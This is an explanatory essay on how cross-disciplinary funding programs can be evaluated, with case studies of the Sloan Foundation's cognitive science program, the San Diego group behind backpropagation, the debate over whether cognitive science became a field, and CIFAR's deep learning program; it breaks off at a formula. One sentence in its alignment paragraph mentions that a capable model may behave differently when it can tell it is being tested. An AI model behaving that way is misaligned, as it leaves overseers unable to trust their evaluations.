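# What cross-disciplinary funding programs have produced in and around AI research

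## What these programs are and how their results can be judged

A cross-disciplinary program is a funding scheme that requires work spanning two or more disciplines or is designed to encourage it. Some programs exclude proposals from a single department. Others pay for an institute, a series of meetings or a shared laboratory and rely on people from different fields to find each other there. Since the 1970s, foundations and governments have set up programs of both kinds to study minds, brains and intelligent machines, and later the effects of AI on society.

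The case for these programs is that some problems need knowledge no single department holds, while universities mostly hire, promote and teach by department. But people from different fields may need extra time to agree and to learn one another's methods and language, according to *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Funders support mixed teams in the hope that the results will be worth that time.

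Funders now face this bet in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A common training method shows why several disciplines are relevant. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model toward the answers people prefer. Building the training procedure is a machine learning problem. Psychologists can study how often people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and philosophers have long argued over whether serving people means giving them what they ask for or what is good for them. Checking a model's goals is also hard, because a capable model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The need for several disciplines doesn't by itself justify a shared grant, since a funder could also pay the psychologist, the philosopher and the engineer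 separately and let them read each other's papers.

### Multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work

A project can span several disciplines without combining them. In multidisciplinary work, researchers from different disciplines study one subject, each group with its own methods and questions. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) describes how members may work in parallel or in sequence and meet occasionally to exchange findings. In a project on driverless cars, for example, engineers might measure braking distances, a lawyer might work out who pays after a crash, and a psychologist might survey passengers about trust. The final report would have three chapters, and any one could be removed without changing the other two.

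In interdisciplinary work, disciplines merge their methods or theories into something shared. One example is signal detection theory. Engineers had worked out mathematically how a radar receiver should tell a faint echo from noise, and in the 1950s psychologists at the University of Michigan used that mathematics to study human perception. A listener who answers "yes, I heard it" on every trial catches every tone but also raises a false alarm on every silent trial, so the number of tones caught is a poor measure of hearing. The theory gives separate measures of how well the listener can tell tone from silence and how readily the listener says yes. It needed both the engineers' mathematics and the psychologists' experiments, which makes it a joint result, meaning a finding, method or tool that needed inputs from at least two disciplines.

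Health researchers often add a third term, "transdisciplinary", for teams that build a shared framework that goes beyond their original disciplines, frequently with partners from outside science. In practice the labels overlap, and even a whole field can be hard to classify. Scholars still dispute whether cognitive science ever became interdisciplinary.

### What a program can produce

A program can produce findings, methods, tools and data, trained people, and institutions such as research centers, degree programs and learned societies. Evaluators rely heavily on papers and citations, which are easy to count using databases.

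Citation counts measure the influence of findings and famous methods fairly well. They are less reliable for software and datasets, which people can use for years without citing. They barely reflect training. For example, a doctoral student who learns a second field's methods on a project and uses them for thirty years adds almost nothing to that project's count. The National Academies make a similar point about professional ties, which can lead to later collaborations that co-author records do not show. They also give the example of research funding for smart cities, which led to new technical groups and dedicated meetings inside computer science societies, results that citation counts would not include.

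Even publication and citation measures can mislead. A few highly cited articles can inflate a team's total, and a journal's impact factor is an average across its articles, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Bozeman and Boardman (2013), in *An Evidence-Based Assessment of Research Collaboration and Team Science*, also relay the concern that some co-authors are listed for reasons other than their expertise. A paper with authors from five departments may therefore reflect less mixing of expertise than it seems to.

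Institutions and follow-on grants, by contrast, are easy to mistake for results. A new degree program shows that a university found the students and the money, but its staff may still have produced nothing jointly. Grants are even harder to judge, since evaluators sometimes count money raised as an output when it is also an input. The National Academies' Keck Futures Initiative spent 15 years and a $40 million grant from the W. M. Keck Foundation on think-tank-style conferences, where participants could compete for seed money to pursue the ideas that came up. The seed grants show which ideas the organizers liked, but judging the results requires finding out what the winners did with the money.

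### Three questions

Three questions separate what a program achieved from what merely happened near it:

1. Was there a joint result?
2. Did the funding cause it?
3. Would single-discipline grants of the same size have done as well?

Someone who knows the fields involved can usually tell whether a result is joint by reading the work and asking what would remain without each discipline's contribution. Evaluators also ask the teams themselves, who know the work well but have a stake in the answer.

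It is harder to judge whether the funding caused the result, because that depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the program. Evaluators can't observe this, so they have to estimate it from people who did not get the money, who usually differ from those who did. This produces a selection effect, which is a difference in results that comes from whom the funder chose, or whom later writers remembered, rather than from the funding. For example, a program that selects exceptionally talented people will have talented alumni even if its funding had no effect.

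Selection effects also persist after fairly careful attempts to remove them. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports an analysis by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) of more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs in four countries. First-time winners tended to have higher citation rates, which the institute attributes to funders picking better research. The team then compared only applicants who had just won with those who had just missed, two groups of similar quality. Among those who applied again, the ones who had first been turned down had the higher citation impact. The team's explanation is that rejected researchers tend to reapply when their work has gone well in the meantime, while the others drop out of the data. This is more likely than the explanation that rejection spurs people on.

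Testing whether a mixed program does better than single-discipline grants requires a comparison that is rarer in the records than one with rejected applicants, who show, at best, what happens with less money. The same money would have to go to the same problem, split up by discipline, and a funder who has just committed to mixed teams seldom runs that alternative alongside. The result also depends on the measure. Counting joint results favors the mixed program, which was set up to produce them, while counting articles in each discipline's leading journals may favor single-discipline grants. The 2005 National Academies report recommended balancing the two kinds of measure, by considering whether work helped create a new field or gave practical answers to society's questions as well as whether it was excellent by disciplinary standards. It did not specify how to weigh one against the other,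 and any verdict on value for money depends on that.

Foreign aid has a neater version of the same test, called "cash benchmarking", in which evaluators ask whether an aid program does more good than giving its recipients the money it costs. Daniel Handel, formerly of the US Agency for International Development, described it in a talk that the National Academies summarized. In 2013 Handel and colleagues set up two randomized trials on this principle, one comparing $142 in cash per person with a standard nutrition program. For research, the equivalent of cash would be ordinary grants of the same total value.

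### The usual evidence

Four kinds of evidence recur. The table below rates them on the Maryland Scientific Methods scale, a five-level ranking of how convincingly a study design isolates cause. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for the British public funder UK Research and Innovation, puts before-and-after comparisons with a control group at level 3 and randomized trials at level 5. The other two placements follow from the review's description of the scale.

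| Evidence | What stands in for the counterfactual | Level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's own review | Usually nothing beyond the reviewers' judgment | 1 at most | Reviewers look at winners only, and the funder has a stake in the verdict |
| Matched comparison | Similar grants or researchers outside the program | 2, or 3 with a baseline | Evaluators can match only on what they can see |
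| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | The change in the control group over the same years | 3 | Both groups must have been on the same path beforehand |
| Randomized trial | Applicants who lost the draw | 5 | Needs many similar awards |

A funder's review can be good evidence of whether a joint result exists, because expert reviewers read the work. It is weak evidence of whether the program caused that result, and almost useless for judging what the money would have produced if spent elsewhere.

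*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) is an unusually relevant example of a matched comparison. It compared six of the transdisciplinary tobacco research centers that the US National Cancer Institute launched in 1999 with ordinary grants for tobacco research from the National Institutes of Health. The centers contained 39 main research projects, each about the size of an ordinary grant. Tobacco scientists helped pick two comparison groups that resembled these projects in timing, scope and topic. One group had 21 grants that ran for ten years, and the other had 39 grants matched to the centers' mix of mostly five-year projects.

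Over the decade, the centers produced 579 papers, the long grants 359, and the mostly short grants 251. The centers started slowly, with 6 papers in their second year compared with 28 from the long grants, but had overtaken them by year five. Hall and colleagues concluded that the center model had overall advantages for productivity and collaboration.

The centers' projects averaged 1.66 papers a year each, compared with 1.70 for the long grants and 1.01 for the shorter ones. At that rate, the 39 center projects would account for about 370 of the 579 papers. The rest presumably came from pilot studies, shared facilities and collaborations between centers, which the centers had extra funds for and which the per-project figures exclude. A good part of the centers' lead in total papers may therefore reflect extra money rather than the mixing of disciplines. However, the long grants' average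 depends heavily on two very productive grants held by the same scientist, and without them it falls to 1.09. The centers also published more consistently. Only one of their projects published nothing, compared with ten of the shorter grants, though regular meetings and a formal midcourse review could explain that without transdisciplinarity. Average journal impact factors were about the same in all three groups. None of these measures shows whether the papers contained joint results.

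A before-and-after comparison with a control group would have added a baseline. If winners go from two papers a year to four while similar rejected applicants go from two to three, the evaluator credits the grant with one extra paper a year. This estimate is valid only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the grant, which is hard to check and doubtful when reviewers chose the winners for their promise.

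Randomization removes that doubt, but Frontier Economics found only one randomized trial of a research or innovation program, despite a targeted search. In that trial, Kleine and colleagues studied a British scheme that had used a lottery to give small firms vouchers worth up to £5,000 to spend on outside experts. Winning made firms more likely to get other outside funding for innovation and to set up new ways of managing it, but the researchers found no lasting effect on patents or trademarks. About a third of the winners never used the voucher. The trial was possible because the awards were small, similar and numerous (about 3,100), whereas a funder that builds one institute, or one consortium of a hundred laboratories, has only one case to study.

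Other features of research complicate every evaluation design. Scientists often hold several grants at once, results can take many years to matter, and in a small new field a funder may support everyone eligible, leaving no control group. Many projects fail while a few succeed enormously, so a short-run average can be badly misleading. The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) includes a proposal to hold lotteries only among borderline applicants, which would give evaluators a fair comparison while reviewers still pick the clear winners. That could work for a program with dozens of mid-sized awards.

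### Scoring the mix of fields

Reading papers for joint results is slow, and analysts with thousands of papers to get through often use a number instead. The most common is the Rao–Stirling diversity index, which measures how widely a paper's references spread across fields:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

Here p_i is the share of references from field i, and d_ij is the distance between fields i and j, from 0 for fields that are effectively the same to 1 for fields with nothing in common. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of fields counts twice.

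Imagine a paper that takes 50% of its references from computer science, 30% from psychology and 20% from philosophy. Let the distances be 0.8 between computer science and psychology, 0.6 between computer science and philosophy, and 0.4 between psychology and philosophy (all invented for the example). The three products are:

- computer science and psychology: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.120
- computer science and philosophy: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.060
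- psychology and philosophy: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024

They add up to 0.204, and doubling gives Δ = 0.408. If every distance were 1, the same shares would give 0.62, so the closeness of the fields lowers Δ by about a third. An analyst who counts each pair once would report 0.204 for the same paper, so it is worth checking how two studies count pairs before comparing their figures.

The distances between subjects are calculated from citation patterns. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), for instance, builds a profile of each subject from how often papers cite it together with each other subject. The distance between two subjects is one minus the cosine similarity of their profiles. The study then applies the formula to the papers that cite a given work, which measures who took the work up. The worked example instead applies it to the work's own references,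 which measures what the work drew on. Both measures are called interdisciplinarity.

Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, explain the advantage of including distance. When a database splits a field or adds a new label, a plain count of fields jumps, but an index that includes distance barely changes if the new category nearly duplicates an old one. The drawback is that a single figure combines the number of fields, how evenly the references fall among them and how far apart they are. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) argues that the formula cannot separate these three properties because it has only two factors. A paper split evenly between two fields at a distance of 0.816 scores 0.408, the same as the example above, which has one more field.

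What the index cannot show at all is whether anyone integrated anything. The report on driverless cars, with its three detachable chapters, would score high. Rafols and Meyer therefore pair diversity with coherence, the degree to which the cited works are already linked to one another. References that come from distant fields and have few links between them suggest that the paper may be connecting things for the first time. If they come from distant fields but are closely linked, the paper probably belongs to a specialty that others have already built. That is a better clue, though still only a clue, since a list of unrelated references is also what a careless author produces. (Pivot size, which measures how far a paper lies from its author's own earlier work, has the same limit.)

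A high score also does not mean that the work is good. Rafols and Meyer knew of many anecdotes about breakthroughs between fields, but of no systematic evidence that more interdisciplinary research was better. The index alone could not have provided that evidence, because a paper that misunderstands psychology and philosophy gets the same 0.408 as one that understands both.

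## Founding a new field: the Sloan Foundation and cognitive science

Cognitive science studies thinking as a kind of information processing, whether in people, animals or machines. In the mid-1970s it was a loose set of collaborations among psychologists, linguists and AI researchers. Ten years later it had a journal, a learned society, research centers and degree programs, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder in New York, had paid for a good part of this. Few funders have tried to create a whole field, and researchers have had more than forty years to debate whether this attempt worked.

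### What Sloan paid for

The psychologist George Miller, who advised the Sloan Foundation, wrote in a 2003 memoir that the foundation had just finished a program in neuroscience and its officers wanted to bridge the gap between the study of the brain and the study of the mind. In Miller's account, Sloan gave grants to several universities on condition that they spend the money on communication between disciplines. Histories of the field usually put the total at between $15 million and $20 million over roughly a decade. Recipients included the University of California, San Diego, MIT, Berkeley and Pennsylvania. Much of the money went to centers, visitors, meetings and postdoctoral fellowships, so Sloan was mostly paying for contact between researchers and left them to choose the experiments.

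In 1978 Miller and two co-authors wrote a report on the state of the field for the foundation's advisers. They held that the field had been brought into existence by a common objective, "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realizes them. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) quotes the passage and reproduces the report's best-known diagram, a hexagon with psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology at its corners. Lines between the corners mark strong and weak links. According to *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024), only psychology and linguistics had strong links to the other disciplines.

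Miller later explained that each line in the hexagon stood for work that already existed in 1978. Sloan was therefore choosing among people who already collaborated, which makes it hard to say what the foundation caused. At an MIT symposium on September 11, 1956, Miller had presented work on the limits of short-term memory, Noam Chomsky a new theory of grammar, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon a program that proved theorems in logic. Miller later called that day the birthday of cognitive science. Such meetings had received private money even earlier. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* (2024) describes a series of conferences that the Josiah Macy Foundation supported from 1946 to 1953, where mathematicians, engineers and anthropologists discussed feedback and control in animals and machines.

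The journal *Cognitive Science* also came before the report. Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, from artificial intelligence, launched it in 1977 with Allan Collins and Donald Norman, from psychology. Its first volume covered far fewer fields than the hexagon. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, counted eight articles by computer scientists, six by psychologists and one by authors from both fields.

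Sloan's part in the Cognitive Science Society is clearer. Abrahamsen and Bechtel attribute the 1979 La Jolla Conference on Cognitive Science, which the organizers announced as the society's first annual meeting, to the foundation's grant to San Diego. The society took over the journal the following year. Degree programs then spread well beyond the universities that Sloan had supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science*, more than sixty universities in North America and Europe have cognitive science programs. That is evidence of demand from students and deans, but little evidence of what the programs taught. As late as 1993, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop to assess undergraduate teaching in the field and recommend what to do next, as Stillings (1993) reported in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*.

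Among the people the program supported, Miller singled out Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell's medical school, whose grant helped start cognitive neuroscience. But the group with the largest effect on AI was at San Diego.

### The San Diego group

Psychologists at the University of California, San Diego were combining disciplines before Sloan funding arrived. George Mandler, the first chair of the psychology department, had hired three young cognitive psychologists in the 1960s: Donald Norman, David Rumelhart and Peter Lindsay. With their students, they built a computer model of memory that drew on artificial intelligence, psychology and linguistics. At the end of their 1975 book on this work, they suggested that such efforts might be creating a new field, "cognitive science". The book was one of the first two to use the term.

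Like most cognitive scientists of the time, they used symbolic models, which store facts as discrete items, such as "the pencil is in the desk", and apply explicit rules to them. By the late 1970s, these models still learned little from experience and broke down outside the narrow problems they were built for.

In June 1979 a roomful of neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and electrical engineers met at San Diego and found that they had been working on related ideas. Two visiting scholars, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist James Anderson, had organized the meeting. Abrahamsen and Bechtel treat it as the turning point in the revival of artificial neural networks, which most researchers had abandoned around 1970. By January 1982 Rumelhart and a younger colleague, James McClelland, had rebuilt the old memory group around networks and renamed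 it the PDP group, for "parallel distributed processing". In a distributed network, a pattern across many units represents a concept such as "pencil", and each unit takes part in many patterns. Besides Hinton, the group's members over time included Terrence Sejnowski and Paul Smolensky, who both had doctorates in physics, and the linguist Jeffrey Elman.

The group published *Parallel Distributed Processing* in two volumes in 1986. A chapter in the first volume presented backpropagation, the learning procedure that developers still use to train neural networks, including large language models.

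### How backpropagation works

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on. Learning means changing the weights until the network gives the right answers.

In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt published a procedure for training a single layer of weights. It relies on comparing each output with the correct answer to see which weights to raise or lower. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this kind cannot solve certain simple problems, such as telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Adding a "hidden" layer between input and output removes the limit but makes training harder, because the correct answer doesn't show what each hidden unit should have done.

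Backpropagation solves this by working out how much each weight, however deep in the network, contributed to the error. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output in a row. If the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, then the hidden unit's value is 0.5 and the output is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the output is too low by 0.8.

Now consider what a small increase in each weight would do. The second weight multiplies the hidden unit's value, so raising it by a tiny amount raises the output by 0.5 times that amount. The first weight acts on the output only through the second, so raising it by a tiny amount raises the output by 0.4 times as much. Multiplying these effects by the shortfall of 0.8 gives each weight its share of the correction:

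- second weight: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- first weight: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

If the trainer raises each weight by half its share, the weights become 0.6 and 0.66, and the output rises from 0.2 to about 0.4. Repeating the procedure brings it closer to 1. In a longer chain, the same multiplication continues backward one layer at a time, which gives the method its name. Real units also pass their total through a smooth curve, whose slope becomes one more factor in each product. The curve must be smooth because a sudden step, like the switch from off to on in Rosenblatt's units, has no useful slope.

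Backpropagation's great advantage is that it finds every weight's effect with one forward pass and one backward pass. Nudging each weight and running the network again would also work, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for every correction.

### Who paid, and was it a joint result?

The method became famous through a short paper in *Nature*, also in 1986, by Rumelhart, Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams. They thanked two funders, neither of them Sloan: the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research agency, and the System Development Foundation, a charity that had grown out of a defense software company.

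Sloan's contribution came earlier, through a grant to San Diego that was running in 1979 and, by most accounts, paid for the fellowship that brought Hinton there. Hinton later led a Canadian program that kept a small group of this kind going for years. Sloan helped to assemble the people at San Diego, and others paid for the years of research that followed. How much credit Sloan deserves depends on whether the group would have formed anyway. Rumelhart and Norman were already at San Diego and working across disciplines, but Hinton was British and had no obvious reason to be in California, so a modest sum for visitors may well have mattered more than its size suggests.

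Backpropagation would probably have appeared without any of these funders. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the same backward calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos proposed using it to train networks in work that began with his 1974 Harvard dissertation, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at versions of it in the mid-1980s. The San Diego group added convincing demonstrations, above all that hidden units could learn useful features of a problem on their own, and a receptive audience of psychologists and computer scientists.

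Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and Linnainmaa needed no psychology to find it, so it isn't a joint result by the test of asking what would remain without each discipline. The 1986 volumes contain better candidates, such as the model of how children learn the English past tense. Young children often say "falled", which they never hear from adults. The standard explanation was that they had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a single network on pairs of verbs and past tenses, gave it no rule, and got similar mistakes. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince defended the older view in a long 1988 critique, arguing that people form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory.

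Whichever side was right, the argument could not have taken place within one discipline, because it needed records of children's speech, a linguistic account of the past tense and a working network. It did not need backpropagation. The past-tense network had a single layer of adjustable weights and learned by a version of Rosenblatt's older procedure. The group's most clearly joint result was therefore separate from its most influential one, backpropagation, and a funder who looked only at influence would have credited the mixture of disciplines with the wrong work.

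The volumes also went against the field's starting assumptions. As Gentner points out, early cognitive scientists took mental representations to be symbolic, yet the journal and the conference gave network researchers space in the 1980s, amid fierce arguments. If Sloan had required its centers to agree on a theory in 1978, it would have been a theory about symbols.

### Did a field form?

In 2019 Rafael Núñez, of San Diego's own department of cognitive science, and five colleagues published an assessment in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the title *What happened to cognitive science?* Their standard came from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a successful research program has a "hard core" of shared assumptions and keeps making new discoveries from it. They looked for signs of such a core in four places. The table draws on the accounts of their results in Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology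 is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, in Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, and in Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*

| Indicator | What Núñez and colleagues examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Affiliations in 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology over half, computer science 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3%, anthropology 1%; departments of cognitive science under 10% |
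| Citations | Journals that cited *Cognitive Science*, or that it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | 23% fewer journals by the end; psychology dominant, no anthropology or philosophy journals, computer science journals gone |
| Faculty | Fields in which the teachers in cognitive science programs had earned their doctorates | No anthropologists; strong in psychology at Rensselaer, linguistics at Johns Hopkins and neuroscience at Central European University |
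| Curricula | Courses that the programs require | No required course in anthropology and no consistent curriculum across universities |

"What happened to cognitive science?" (Núñez et al., 2019) concluded that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science, which had never grown from a multidisciplinary effort into a coherent interdisciplinary field.

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries in reply. The commentators objected mainly to the word "failed", and several accepted the imbalance. Gentner had described it herself in 2010, after counting the authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in each decade. Psychologists made up about a quarter of them in 1978 and over half in 2008, and Gentner joked that on that trend all the authors would be psychologists by 2038.

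Gentner objects that unity was never the aim. She sent the article to Norman and Collins, two of the society's three founders, and asked whether they had meant the field to have integrated theories. Norman answered that he had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins recalled only that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues and could use a shared journal. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, also argues that many early researchers never intended a single coherent field.

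These recollections are not strong evidence, because they came forty years later from people who had just read an article calling their project a failure. In *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, for instance, French (2019) also thinks that the field is doing well, but adds that it has not followed the path its founders expected. Documents from the 1970s are more useful and mostly support Gentner. The 1978 report referred to a common objective, which is much weaker than a common theory, and *Cognitive Science* has always had the subtitle "A Multidisciplinary Journal".

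But the founders did set a standard when Collins warned in the journal's first issue that the editors would probably reject work that belonged to only one established discipline. Coltheart tested the journal against this standard by reading all 131 papers it published in 2021. He judged that 77 (59%) drew on at least two disciplines and 54 (41%) drew on only one. So the field falls well short of even the modest aim its defenders attribute to it.

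Coltheart's reading also shows that counting departments can miss much of the influence of other fields. Of the 131 papers, 26 (20%) drew on artificial intelligence, 18 (14%) on philosophy and 6 (5%) on anthropology. Núñez and colleagues had found that computer science, philosophy and anthropology made up 8.5%, 3% and 1% of affiliations. The two counts cover different years, and Coltheart made the judgments alone. He was also arguing that all cognitive science must involve cognitive psychology, and he found cognitive psychology in all 131 papers, including three that he elsewhere calls purely linguistics or purely AI. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many psychologists in the journal use other fields' ideas.

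Schunn mainly criticizes the statistics behind the citation indicator. Núñez and colleagues grouped journals by hierarchical cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the most similar journals and groups until they form a single tree, so each journal can sit on only one branch. The method would probably put a journal with 40% of its citation links to psychology, 30% to linguistics and 30% to computer science on the psychology branch, and the tree would not show the other 60% of its links. A successful mixed journal could therefore look like a psychology journal. Schunn also notes that in Núñez and colleagues' clusters, *Cognitive Science*, *Cognition* and *Topics in Cognitive Science* form an increasingly tight group between 2000 and 2014 and move away from the traditional cognitive psychology journals.

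This is a good criticism of the trees, but it does not affect the count of affiliations, and journals that cite one another do not necessarily share a theory. Schunn separately argues that departments differ so much because none can master six disciplines, and those that compete for students and money do better to specialize. Variety also protects the field, since a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt every department if they all depended on neuroscience. This would not satisfy a funder who wanted a standard curriculum, but it explains the pattern without assuming that anyone failed.

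Bender, an anthropologist by background, agrees that her discipline has nearly vanished from *Cognitive Science* but defends the variety that remains. She examined 442 articles from the themed collections in the first ten years of *Topics in Cognitive Science* and found that 55 (12%) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But that journal's editors recruit work from outside the mainstream, so the figure reflects what invitations can achieve more than what the field produces unprompted.

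Her point about the relative size of the two fields is more telling. The American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association 10,000, or about 12 to 1. In *Cognitive Science*, psychology affiliations outnumber anthropology affiliations by more than 50 to 1, so membership alone explains only part of the gap. But few anthropologists study cognition, and Bender estimates that psychology has between ten and a hundred times as many potential contributors. At the upper end, this difference alone would explain the near absence of anthropologists. She also shows why citation counts miss those who do contribute. One paper in *Cognitive Science*, on how people in rural Madagascar think about death, cited 51 sources. Over half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals.

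Bender argues that a subject as elusive as the mind calls for several approaches at once, and that agreement on one core would narrow the questions people ask. The revival of neural networks supports her case for diversity, since it came from people who rejected the prevailing assumptions. It gives less support to the field's present makeup, because a journal in which most authors are psychologists has less of the variety she defends.

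McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) reject the assessment outright in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*. They argue that its criteria do not fit the field, which they see as thriving in both research and teaching. They work at Rensselaer, one of the universities whose departments Núñez and colleagues assessed, so they know the teaching firsthand but also have a stake in the conclusion.

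Núñez and colleagues replied in 2020 that the key distinction was between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, and that cognitive science had begun as multidisciplinary and stayed that way. They had never denied that lively collaborations existed, so examples of them did not answer the argument. They still saw no shared conceptual core or consistent curriculum, and they asked that any assessment of the field rest on data. Their description is fair, but whether it amounts to failure depends on whether a shared core was the goal. Sloan had asked its universities for communication between disciplines, which is much easier to achieve.

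Later studies have not settled the matter, partly because they measure different things. Abburu and Mukherjee compared the main cognitive science journals with leading psychology journals from 2012 to 2022. In the cognitive science journals, 57% of first authors came from psychology departments, close to the 59% in *Psychological Science*. Eight of the ten most frequent keywords were the same. The two found only on the cognitive science list were "computational modelling" and "language acquisition", which fits the two disciplines that had been closest to psychology from the start.

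Cognitive science looks more interdisciplinary in studies of what its literature draws on than in studies of who writes it. Carollo, Fong and colleagues (2025) mapped which works appear together in the reference lists of 13,414 documents on cognitive science, and found that all six of the original disciplines had shaped the literature. Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, compared the texts of papers by computer and found a balanced engagement with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Both results could hold even if psychologists write most of the papers, as long as those psychologists read widely.

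Gentner is still worried about the place of artificial intelligence in cognitive science. She cites Cooper's analysis of the fields that authors have selected for their submissions to *Cognitive Science* since 2002. Between the earliest years of the data and 2015–2019, psychology fell from 78.0% of submissions to 70.7% and linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2%, while computer science and AI fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. She suggests that one reason is that many AI researchers now work in industry, on projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. She wants the journal to stop requiring new experiments on people in every paper, so that a good computer simulation is enough by itself.

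## Small groups with long funding: CIFAR, the Gatsby Unit and an MIT center

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a 1983 grant of $62,000 from the Sloan Foundation, shared with Terrence Sejnowski, for a series of workshops. Twenty years later the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit in Toronto, paid Hinton to run workshops on much the same subject, and kept paying for the next decade. Three members of that program, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. People who argue for patient, cross-disciplinary funding often cite the program, though it is a better example of patient funding than of cross-disciplinary funding.

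### How the CIFAR program worked

CIFAR opened in 1982 and started its first program, on artificial intelligence and robotics, a year later. Hinton joined as a fellow in 1987 after moving to Toronto, left for London in 1998 and was back by 2001. CIFAR then gave him $10,000 to develop a proposal. About 15 people, from computer scientists to biologists, made the case to Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programs to start. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes the proposal as a plan to draw on many disciplines to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and then to build machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR approved the program in 2004 under the name Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception.

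Members kept their jobs at their own universities. Mann (2019), in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, reports that each program usually meets twice a year, often next to a relevant conference, and that CIFAR covers travel and pays fellows a stipend. Fellows present unfinished work for the others to criticize. Funding runs for five years, and most programs win at least one renewal. Hinton's group held its December workshops in Vancouver, where the main machine learning conference of the time met, and followed the conference to Spain in 2011.

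From 2005 the program also ran a five-day summer school, modeled on one Hinton had led in San Diego. The organizers picked 28 students by competition for the first one, and over 2,700 people have attended since. The program still exists as CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, most recently renewed in 2025.

Accounts of the budget differ about tenfold, from roughly $10 million over ten years to $10 million a year. Hinton's CV lists $2.5 million for the five years from 2004 and the same again in 2009, or $500,000 a year. These are presumably Canadian dollars, because the CV labels several American grants as US dollars. According to an evaluation by Canada's federal innovation department, which helps fund CIFAR, the program spent $796,000 in 2016 and $1.25 million in 2019, its most expensive year, long after deep learning had become famous (ISED, 2022). CIFAR's entire revenue in 2016 was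 $19 million, so a budget of $10 million a year for one program is not credible. The lower estimate may include some of CIFAR's own staff and overheads, but those came to only about a quarter of its research spending in 2016–2021. At that rate, they would raise the $5 million on Hinton's CV to about $6.6 million.

Half a million dollars split among researchers in several countries does not pay for laboratories. In the same years, other Canadian funders gave Hinton a research chair worth $200,000 a year, a personal research grant of about $120,000 a year and some $488,000 for computing equipment. Such outside funding was typical. ISED found that 51 of the 58 Canada-based CIFAR researchers who answered its survey (88%) also had money from the federal research councils. The councils mostly pay for salaries and equipment, while CIFAR mostly pays for people to meet.

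### From the 2006 papers to ImageNet

When the program began, most researchers thought that networks with many layers were impractical. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the correction by the weights and by the slope of the layer's response curve, and the S-shaped curve that most people used has a slope of at most 0.25. With weights near 1, at most about a millionth of the correction (0.25¹⁰) remains after ten layers, so the early layers hardly learn.

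In 2006 Hinton published a way around this with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, both recent doctoral students. They trained the first layer alone, without labels, until it captured regularities in the data, such as the strokes in pictures of handwritten digits. They then trained a second layer on the first layer's output, and so on. They used the correct answers only at the end, to adjust the whole network. This "pretraining" gave the network sensible starting weights.

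Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a group of visible units for the data, a group of hidden units, and connections between the groups but none within them. The training rule compares the data with the machine's own reconstruction of it:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\right)$$

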